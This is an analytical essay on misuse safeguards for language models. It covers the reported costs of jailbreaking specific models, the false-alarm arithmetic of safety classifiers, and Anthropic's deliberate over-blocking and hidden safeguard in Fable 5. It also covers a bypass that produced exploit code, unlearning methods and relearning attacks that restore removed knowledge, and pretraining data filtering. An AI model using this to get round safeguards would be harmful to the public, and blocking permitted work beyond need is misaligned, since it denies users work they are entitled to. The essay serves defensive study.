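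A universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that worked in every area tested, cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and a jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also broken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that finding one by the method it used would probably cost more than $14,000, over 240 times the cost for Grok 4.5.

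These prices apply to an attacker who puts in little effort and uses known methods. FAR.AI reports that expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks for some models about tenfold, and it withheld some attacks from the test. The test also covered each model's safeguards as a whole, including refusal training, so we can't tell from it how much the classifiers contributed. The low prices probably reflect how much a company has invested more than any technical limit, because other developers already run defences against every type of weakness that FAR.AI found. An attacker who can choose between models will pick the one that is cheapest to jailbreak, provided it is capable enough for the task.

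### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when prohibited requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are prohibited. Its classifier catches 99% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. It then flags 99 prohibited requests and about 5,000 permitted ones, so only about 1.9% of its alarms are correct.

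In general, the share of alarms that are right is

P(prohibited | flagged) = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

where b is the base rate (the share of all requests that are prohibited, here 1 in 100,000), r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false positive rate. Raising r from 99% to 100% would add a single correct alarm. Halving f would remove about 2,500 false ones and raise the share of correct alarms to 3.8%. With a false positive rate of 0.38%, the refusal rate of the first Constitutional Classifiers, there would be about 38,000 false alarms and only one alarm in 385 would be right.

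The share of requests that are prohibited matters just as much. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were prohibited, about two thirds of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. A developer who uses a test set that is half prohibited content will therefore measure far higher precision than the classifier achieves in use.

How a developer can reasonably respond to an alarm depends on the share of alarms that are false. If 98% are false, withholding a single answer still does the user little harm, but closing the account after each alarm would punish about 50 innocent people for each person who had asked for something prohibited. Human reviewers could sort the alarms, but if each took a hypothetical two minutes, 5,100 alarms would take 170 hours.

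A false positive rate of 0.05% is negligible for most users, but the mistakes aren't spread evenly. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all the false alarms fell on them, the classifier would block 5% of legitimate biology requests. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% also covers only classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and each additional subject with its own classifier adds false alarms.

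### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic deliberately accepted many more mistaken blocks when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model had the same underlying weights as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set the cybersecurity classifiers to block requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls this range of requests a safety margin and says the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

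Setting a classifier's blocking threshold well below the scores of clearly harmful requests catches harmful requests that look fairly innocent and gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose that clearly harmful requests score at least 0.8 out of 1, and that a jailbreak lowers a request's score by 0.2. A request that scored 0.8 would then score 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would let it through, while a threshold of 0.3 would still block it. But the lower threshold would also block every permitted request scoring between 0.3 and 0.7.

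Despite the margin, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, then restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

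Anthropic argues that the bypass reached only borderline material. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though others with access to those models could check the comparison. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and gives little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

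Anthropic went further in biology and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Legitimate and dangerous biology overlap a great deal. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the developers of the blood pressure drug captopril had to isolate toxic parts of snake venom.

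When a biology classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, instead of refusing it. Anthropic calls this a fallback. If the classifier blocks a question about a blood test by mistake, the user still gets an answer from a good model and may not notice the difference. But a professional biologist could lose the capability that was their whole reason for using Fable 5.

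According to Anthropic's support page, the classifiers run on every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and the switch to another model is meant to be visible to users. Anthropic initially hid another Fable 5 safeguard, which limited help with developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company had apologised, made that safeguard visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A hidden safeguard makes false positives harder to count, because users can mistake a deliberately limited answer for an ordinary bad one.

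In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 itself should now answer most everyday health questions and questions from students. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

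In the main text of the announcement, Anthropic doesn't say what share of biology requests fell back before or after the change. An 85% reduction could mean a drop from 60% to 9%, or from 2% to 0.3%, which would be very different for a biologist. Anthropic also doesn't say there how many harmful requests the classifier misses. It says it checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could be used for good or harm, but gives no rate. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much safety, if any, the company gave up to make the model more useful.

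Anthropic now also checks who is asking when a request could come from either a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to some Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

### A classifier for images, with published error rates

Image classifiers have the same problem with rare events, and until recently the public had very little information about their errors. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. Services have long compared uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, but this method cannot find new images, including AI-generated ones. OpenAI's classifier scores previously unidentified images to help human reviewers decide which to check first. It also estimates whether an image is AI-generated.

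OpenAI developed the classifier with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of such material. Vetted organisations can use it for free, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. In OpenAI's early internal tests, it found about as many abusive images as the company's existing system, with 48% fewer images to review. OpenAI also says that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this is the same result, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flagged images raises precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

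El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that, in a test on images from actual services, reviewers confirmed 72% of the alerts as new abuse material. That is far better than the 1.9% in the base-rate example, but the figure depends on the threshold and on how common such material was among the images. If one image in 100,000 were abusive and the classifier caught 85% of those, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one image in 300,000 to reach 72%. If abusive images were more common, a much less accurate classifier would do equally well. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that, according to the card, precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. ROOST, which makes free safety software, was OpenAI's partner for the launch.

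The classifier's detection rate varied widely by race. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that its main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black in the test set, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. An overall detection rate would not show this gap. If the test set resembles real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

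A lower threshold would catch more of the missed images but give reviewers more false alarms. Better training data might help more, but OpenAI depends on other organisations for it, and the cause of the gap isn't established. Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so comparing the groups is a crude way to find where the classifier fails.

The classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, according to the model card, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. Competing classifiers may have the same weaknesses or worse ones. Rodriguez and colleagues note that the developers of those classifiers publish no model cards, so a service cannot compare error rates when choosing between them.

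## Can knowledge be removed from a trained language model?

A classifier protects a model only while the developer controls access to it. Unlearning changes the model's weights, so its protection should remain even when others have a copy of the weights. Several unlearning methods can make a model fail questions about a subject, but most leave enough of the knowledge in the weights that a little further training can restore it.

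Unlearning has two goals, which are to lose the forget domain and to keep the retain domain. The developer represents each with a sample of text, called the forget set and the retain set, and most methods then minimise a weighted sum:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the second rises as it gets worse on the retain set, and α sets how much the second counts. If α is zero, a model that performs badly on everything is an acceptable solution, and if α is very large, the model barely changes.

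*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats a model retrained without the forget set as the ideal. But retraining a large model usually costs too much, so developers look for a cheaper method that starts from the finished weights.

### Lowering the probability of the forgotten text

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. Training normally raises the probability of each text in the training set, and gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set by minimising

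L_GA(θ) = E[log π_θ(y | x)]

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the answer y to the prompt x, and E is the average over the forget set.

This loss has no lowest value. It is about −0.7 when the answer has a probability of 0.5, −4.6 at 0.01 and −13.8 at one in a million. Each training step therefore keeps changing the weights about as much as before, even after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that general performance soon dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish. Measured forgetting also got worse after a brief improvement, because the measure compares the model with one that never saw the forget set, which would write fluent wrong answers.

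Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, π_ref:

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)]

The logarithm is always above zero, so the loss has a floor. The gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

At the start, the two models give the answer the same probability, so W is 1. With β = 1, W falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. An example therefore affects training less as its answer becomes less probable. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

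One test of NPO used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train another model without some of them and use it as the ideal. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that kept most other performance and gave answers that did not differ significantly from the retrained model's (p > 0.05). With retuned weights, it also passed when forgetting 50% and 90%. These are good results for a method that avoids retraining, but the test compares answers, and two models can give similar answers while storing very different things in their weights.

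### Disrupting the internal vectors

Representation methods ignore the output probabilities and work on the model's latent space. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) writes its loss as

L_RMU(θ) = E_forget[(1/N) Σ ‖M_θ(t) − c·u‖²] + α · E_retain[(1/N) Σ ‖M_θ(t) − M_ref(t)‖²]

M_θ(t) is the internal vector for token t at a chosen layer, M_ref(t) is the same vector in the original model, and N is the number of tokens in the text. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction chosen once at the start, and c sets the target's length.

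The forget term pulls the vector for every token of hazardous text towards the same meaningless target, c·u. The layers above then receive nearly identical input whatever the text was about, so they get little information about its content. The retain term penalises any movement of the vectors for ordinary text. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, a hazardous token had the vector (3, 4), and the target was (8, 6). The forget term for that token would be 5² + 2² = 29, and training would reduce it by moving the vector towards the target.

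The right value of c is hard to choose. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) points out that the natural length of these vectors varies with the input and the layer, while the target stays fixed. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an adaptive variant that scales the target to the vector's length in the original model. RMU is also very sensitive to keywords. According to *An Adversarial Perspective*, a hazardous term distorts the vectors for all the tokens after it.

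Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no fixed target. It trains the model until its vectors on harmful text are perpendicular to the ones it had before, and holds the vectors for ordinary text in place. The aim is to interrupt the internal states that lead to a harmful answer, which is narrower than removing a subject. A later method called MLP Breaking applies a similar idea to the parts of each layer in which researchers believe factual knowledge sits. For each token of the forget set, its loss is

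ReLU(⟨h, h₀⟩ / ‖h₀‖²)

where h is the current output of that part, h₀ is the original output, and ⟨h, h₀⟩ is their inner product. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the pressure stops once the two vectors have nothing in common.

### Training against simulated tampering

Neither NPO nor RMU prepares the model for somebody who will try to undo the change. Tamirisa and colleagues made that part of the training in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), whose method is called TAR. At each round, the program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on the forget domain as an attacker would, and measures how much the copy has regained. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will regain less:

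minimise over θ: E[L_tamper(attack(θ))] + λ · L_retain(θ)

L_tamper is low when the attacked copy still fails. The average runs over many simulated attacks, and λ sets the weight of the retain term. Each update requires a short fine-tuning run, so the method needs a lot of computation. An attacker can also train for longer than the simulated attacks did, or train differently. Tamirisa and colleagues report a tradeoff between tamper resistance and performance on permitted tasks.

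Latent adversarial training is a cheaper relative. The program doesn't fine-tune a copy, but searches for a small change δ to the model's internal vectors h that does the most to restore the unwanted behaviour, and then trains the weights to behave well in spite of it:

minimise over θ, against the worst δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: L(θ, h + δ)

Sheshadri and colleagues proposed a targeted version in 2024 and combined it with existing unlearning methods. The hope is that a model that withstands disturbed vectors will also withstand changed weights. That seems reasonable for small changes, but fine-tuning can change a model by much more than ε.

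### How do researchers test for removal?

The usual test of dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published with RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A public list of dangerous questions would help people who want to cause harm, so the questions cover precursors to the dangerous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed anything reviewers flagged as sensitive.

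Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a good unlearning method should lower a model's score to about that level. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. A low score is weaker evidence than this suggests, because a model whose internal vectors have been scrambled will also score 25%, even if the knowledge is still there.

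To test whether knowledge has been removed, researchers ask the model the same question again, rephrased or translated. They also train probes to pick the right answer from the model's internal vectors, which can reveal knowledge that never reaches the output.

The hardest test of unlearning is retraining. In Deeb and Roger's 2024 version, researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on 80% of them, and test it on the remaining 20%. They keep the two parts as unrelated as possible. One dataset, for example, contains twentieth-century events and their dates, and relearning some of the dates should barely help a model recall the others. If accuracy on the 20% still rises sharply, most of that knowledge must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

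### What came back in 2024

Early results looked encouraging. Li and colleagues tested CUT, a close relative of RMU that steers the model's vectors away from those of an expert and towards those of a novice. Probes on the altered models did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack that broke the original 34-billion-parameter model in under 50 steps got only gibberish from the altered one after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one graphics processor. But the attack used only one prompt from each of two subjects, and one would expect gibberish from a model with scrambled vectors.

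The retraining test gave much worse results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for the best methods of the time. Retraining on other subjects can also restore the forgotten knowledge. Deeb and Roger undid the unlearning of a benchmark's business questions by fine-tuning on other fields such as chemistry.

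*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a LessWrong post, helps to explain this for RMU. A simple intervention on the altered model mostly restored its coherence on hazardous subjects and recovered a significant part of the hazardous knowledge. The post distinguishes a shallow effect, in which RMU floods the model's internal vectors with junk, from a deeper one that keeps some knowledge out of reach even after the junk is removed. If that is right, RMU removes some knowledge or at least makes it harder to recover, but most of the effect measured by the benchmark comes from the junk.

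### Why does it come back?

Work since then has produced several explanations. They overlap, and more than one may be true.

Unlearning may be easy to reverse because it leaves the weights in a sharp minimum of the loss, where any small change moves the model back towards its old behaviour. Fan and colleagues (2025) therefore used sharpness-aware minimization, which lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights, so that the model ends up in a flatter region. Xiao and colleagues tried this with several unlearning losses. It sometimes reduced the recovery slightly, but the gains were inconsistent and often came with worse general performance. Sharpness probably explains part of the problem at most.

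Xiao and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the next, and so on. A few dominant components account for most of the variation. Gradient ascent changed the vectors mainly along those components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components.

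From a linear approximation of training, they derive the share of the change along component k that T steps of retraining will undo:

recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−a · σ_k² · T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that component and a is a constant. Take a dominant component with 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time retraining has undone 90% of the change along the dominant component, it has undone only about 2% along the minor one, and it would need 100 times as many steps to reach 90% there. Dominant components capture what many texts have in common, so almost any related text will push them back.

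*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of retraining text affects how much forgotten material returns. In an earlier benchmark, retraining restored more when its data were closer in topic to the forgotten material. But the on-topic datasets were often larger, so the models had trained on them for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues equalized the number of steps, most of the difference disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the novels.

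They then ran a cleaner experiment on TOFU. The model unlearned ten invented authors, and the test was whether it would again give their full names. One retraining set had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same phrasing. Yoon and colleagues measured how alike two strings are by counting the single-character edits d needed to turn one into the other:

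similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer string)

The set of questions with the same phrasing scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the set about the same authors scored 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the questions with the same phrasing brought the names back, but training on the questions about the same authors restored nothing.

The proposed explanation is that unlearning mostly suppressed stock phrases that recur across many answers, such as "The full name of the author is", and suppressed the names less. In a separate check that did not depend on the model producing such a phrase, the unlearned model still gave the right name about 90% of the time. Retraining on the same phrasing restores the stock phrases, and the model then gives the names again. This kind of unlearning has a lot in common with shallow refusals.

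TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, so the effect may be weaker on real text. Yoon and colleagues also found it with a passage from a biochemistry review about an enzyme involved in blood pressure. Text with the same structure but mostly nonsensical content almost fully restored the model's answers after about 24 steps. But that test used only five questions, and the nonsense text still named the enzyme.

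Both explanations may describe the same thing, because phrasing that recurs throughout a dataset is the kind of shared pattern one would expect to find in the dominant components.

### The best repairs so far

If unlearning mostly changes the components that are easy to restore, a developer can try to make it change the others. Minor component unlearning (MCU), a method by Xiao and colleagues, does this by subtracting the dominant components from the model's internal vectors before computing the loss. It can be combined with CIR, a 2025 method by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant components from each weight update. Xiao and colleagues ran Deeb and Roger's retraining test on Llama-3.1-8B. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

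| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | MMLU | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0 | – | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

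After RMU, retraining restored 26 of the 29 points that the model had lost on cybersecurity. With all three techniques combined, retraining restored 6 of the 32 points lost, and the retrained model scored barely above guessing on biology. The combination is a large improvement on the 2024 methods.

Most of it comes from CIR. Without CIR, MCU lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining by only 4 points for MLP Breaking and by less than one point for RMU. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after retraining, which on cybersecurity fell from 17.0 to 5.7 points when they added MCU to CIR. About half of that drop came from a rise in the score before retraining, from 20.2% to 25.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so the lower score of 20.2% does not show better forgetting. The score after retraining is the fairer measure, and it fell by 5.6 points.

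Xiao and colleagues' formula also suggests a limit, since recovery approaches 100% for every component if T is large enough. They argue that the minor components would be hard to rebuild even with a large T, because the updates along them cancel out across examples. This is not settled, because the argument rests on the same linear approximation, and they leave other ways of recovering knowledge to future work.

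Yoon and colleagues used a simpler repair. Before unlearning, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget set into many forms, which cut its similarity to the retraining questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining no longer brought back any names. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, which did less damage. Its average score on the authors it was supposed to remember was 0.31, against 0.16 with the original forget set. Paraphrases from a small open-weight model worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's, so the method doesn't need an expensive model. It is not yet known whether it would work for a subject like virology, which isn't a list of questions with one-word answers.

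The most thorough fix is to replace the old weights by training a new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues first tested an idealised case, training a model that had an unwanted capability to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. The model learned to behave correctly, but a little retraining brought the capability back, which showed that it had remained in the weights. They then used a model that had already undergone unlearning to teach a new one with random weights. The new model learned from the teacher's outputs, which no longer contained the unwanted knowledge, and the capability was far harder to restore by retraining.

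Training a fresh model takes a lot of computation, so the method can also start from a copy of the unlearned model whose weights have been partly overwritten with noise. More noise makes the result more resistant to tampering but takes more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That comparison comes from small synthetic tasks in language and arithmetic. A developer who has just finished a large pretraining run would need to repeat most of that computation. The new model can also learn any unwanted knowledge that remains in the unlearned model's outputs.

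Newer methods have not settled the question. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on two small models. But RMU's WMDP scores were also close to guessing, and retraining still exposed its weakness.

### What the methods damage

The losses are much larger on tests close to the forget domain. CUT lowered the MMLU score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 58.5% to 57.0%, and of a 34-billion-parameter model from 72.9% to 69.0%. Li and colleagues found that scores in college biology and college computer science were largely preserved, but scores in virology and computer security fell sharply. The method had removed introductory material that students and defenders need. They used general encyclopedia text as the retain set because closely related text tended to reteach the model the forgotten material. As a result,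 nothing in the training separated hazardous virology from the rest of the subject.

They did not try to unlearn chemistry at all, because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

Cruder methods do more harm. LLMU, which is based on gradient ascent, badly damaged the same 7-billion-parameter model but left most of its hazardous knowledge in place. The model's biology score on WMDP fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 45.2% and its score on a test of conversation fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

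RMU's losses in the table above are also much larger than CUT's. After RMU was used to unlearn biology, the model's MMLU score was 45.5%, so it had lost almost half of its lead over guessing. The two methods, models and retain sets differ, and Xiao and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than RMU. Still, CIR kept MMLU within a point of the original in the same experiments, so unlearning doesn't have to cause such a large loss. However, overall MMLU scores can stay high despite damage to a neighbouring subject, and most of these papers emphasise the overall score.

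### Is this different from refusal training?

Unlearning is supposed to make the targeted knowledge unavailable, so that even a jailbroken model couldn't provide it, whereas refusal training doesn't reward the loss of knowledge.

Yoon and colleagues compared unlearning with training models to decline, using TOFU. They trained some models to answer "I don't know" or to prefer such answers, and unlearned others with gradient ascent or NPO. The models trained to decline stopped giving the names sooner, but retraining brought nearly all the names back within a few steps. The unlearned models also recovered some names, but at consistently lower rates, so unlearning was harder to reverse in this experiment.

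Current unlearning methods do not fully remove knowledge from a trained model. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) sort results into suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations, and true forgetting, meaning that the model matches one retrained without the data. They reviewed gradient-based, influence-based and localised editing methods up to mid-2026 and found none that achieves true forgetting. They also argue that hazardous knowledge is one of the cases that require it. Models that read images have the same problem. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) used a range of methods to make a model unlearn the faces of three celebrities, and concluded that many of them hide the knowledge without fully removing it.

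Most current unlearning methods differ from refusal training only in degree. The most likely exception is distillation into fresh weights, because the new model never learned the material unless its teacher passed it on. Leaving the material out of the original training data has the same advantage.

Shallow unlearning can still be useful on a hosted service, where users can't access the weights. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and approved researchers the original one. If a provider also lets customers fine-tune its models, they could undo the unlearning. Rejecting training data about viruses might not prevent this, because Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that harmless-looking data on another subject could have the same effect, and a topic filter would let it through.

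## Does leaving material out of the training data work better?

Data filtering withstands later fine-tuning better than unlearning does, because an attacker has to teach the model the subject from scratch. But the developer must decide before an expensive training run what the model shouldn't know, and can't easily change that decision afterwards.

The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open language models. They trained models from scratch with and without text about biological threats, then tried to teach the missing knowledge to the models trained without it.

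### A filter in two stages

The first stage of their filter searches each document for 6,178 scientific terms. The language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted candidate terms from 15,231 papers on the subjects covered by the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in papers on general biology. A document containing two or more of the terms goes to the second stage, and all others go straight into the training data. Because this stage is only a text search, running it on hundreds of millions of documents takes little compute.

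The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scores each chunk of a flagged document from 0 to 1 and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, a threshold low enough to exclude text that looks only slightly suspicious.

The keyword list also flags too many documents. On labelled test documents, it caught 98% of those on the target subjects, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else. The classifier returns many of these to the training data.

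The strictest version of the filter removed every document flagged by a keyword list. This was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final training phase that uses more scientific and instructional text. When a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase, only 4.96% of that phase's documents were removed. Using both the keyword list and the classifier throughout took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

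### What did the filtered models still know?

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a small part of their remaining text more than once to reach that total.

WMDP has a flaw that makes a model's ignorance hard to measure. Always picking the longest answer to its biology questions would get 46% right, against 25% for random guessing. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly this way, which left 868.

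They also used a cloze test, which never shows the model the options side by side. For each possible answer y to a question x, a program computes the average log probability of the answer's n tokens:

s(y) = (1/n) Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

The answer with the highest s counts as the model's choice. Because the model processes one answer at a time, it can't identify the right one by comparing them.

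| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the final phase | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the cloze test, but on the multiple-choice test they still beat guessing by 50% to 58% of the unfiltered model's margin. Some of that margin may not reflect knowledge, because a question was removed from the test only if all three models had guessed the answer.

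Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the filtered models' low scores. When the team further trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The average score on MMLU and three tests of reading and common sense was 56.05% without filtering and between 55.53% and 57.88% in the three filtered versions above. Almost all of the largest gain came from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Removing virology is unlikely to make a model better at that, so chance differences between training runs can probably shift a score by several points. The small losses on MMLU may also be due to chance.

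On the full set of biology questions, including those that are easy to guess, two of the filtered models scored 40% and 41%. RMU's scores, near 25%, are lower than those of these models, which saw little of the subject in training. The comparison is between different models, but it fits the earlier evidence that much of RMU's effect on the benchmark doesn't come from removing knowledge.

### How much retraining can it withstand?

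O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best earlier methods, which were applied to finished models.

Further training on harmless encyclopedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without meaning to.

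But the attack was small compared with the original training. It used about 0.05% as many tokens and took around 17 hours on two graphics processors. That is 34 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 processor-hours to train one of the models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They also say other attacks might work better than theirs.

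They expect that good training text will be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. Their evidence is that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. That sum also paid for expert-written test questions and covered other subjects, so text on one subject might cost much less. But WMDP excludes the most dangerous material by design, and that material would be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how an attacker's results depend on the quality of the text.

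The team also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, hoping this would make the truth harder to learn. It made the models slightly slower to learn the subject under one kind of test, but it often raised their biology scores. The team suspects that even false text made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. Actively suppressing a subject during pretraining looks more promising. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that this makes the subject harder to restore than filtering alone does.

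### Information that arrives later

Filtering removes facts from the training data, but the model can still use those facts if a user pastes a paper containing them into the prompt or the model finds one through a search tool.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, which were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was in the prompt, but models with circuit breaking did not, because circuit breaking disrupts their processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. The two methods therefore complement each other, and combining them gave the best protection across the attacks tested. However, no defence withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

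O'Brien and colleagues accept that a model probably adds little for a person who can find the right paper. This is most convincing when the answer is in a single document. A capable model could also explain a paper to someone who couldn't follow it, or combine information from several, and multiple-choice questions about one abstract don't measure that kind of help.

The same limitation can be useful on a hosted service, because the provider can keep sensitive material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users, without training a second model.

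Kyle O'Brien, the study's co-lead author, has since warned against relying too much on filtering. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution for open-weight models. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to fail as models become more capable. That is plausible, because a model that reasons better can infer more of what was left out of its training data.

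### Which prohibited content does filtering suit?

Filtering works best on specialist knowledge, such as the details of how a particular virus spreads, because that knowledge appears in a small share of documents and a model is unlikely to work it out from the rest.

Filtering training data works much less well for controlling a model's tone or its willingness to produce harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other 2025 projects in which researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. Those researchers suggested that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it reliably.

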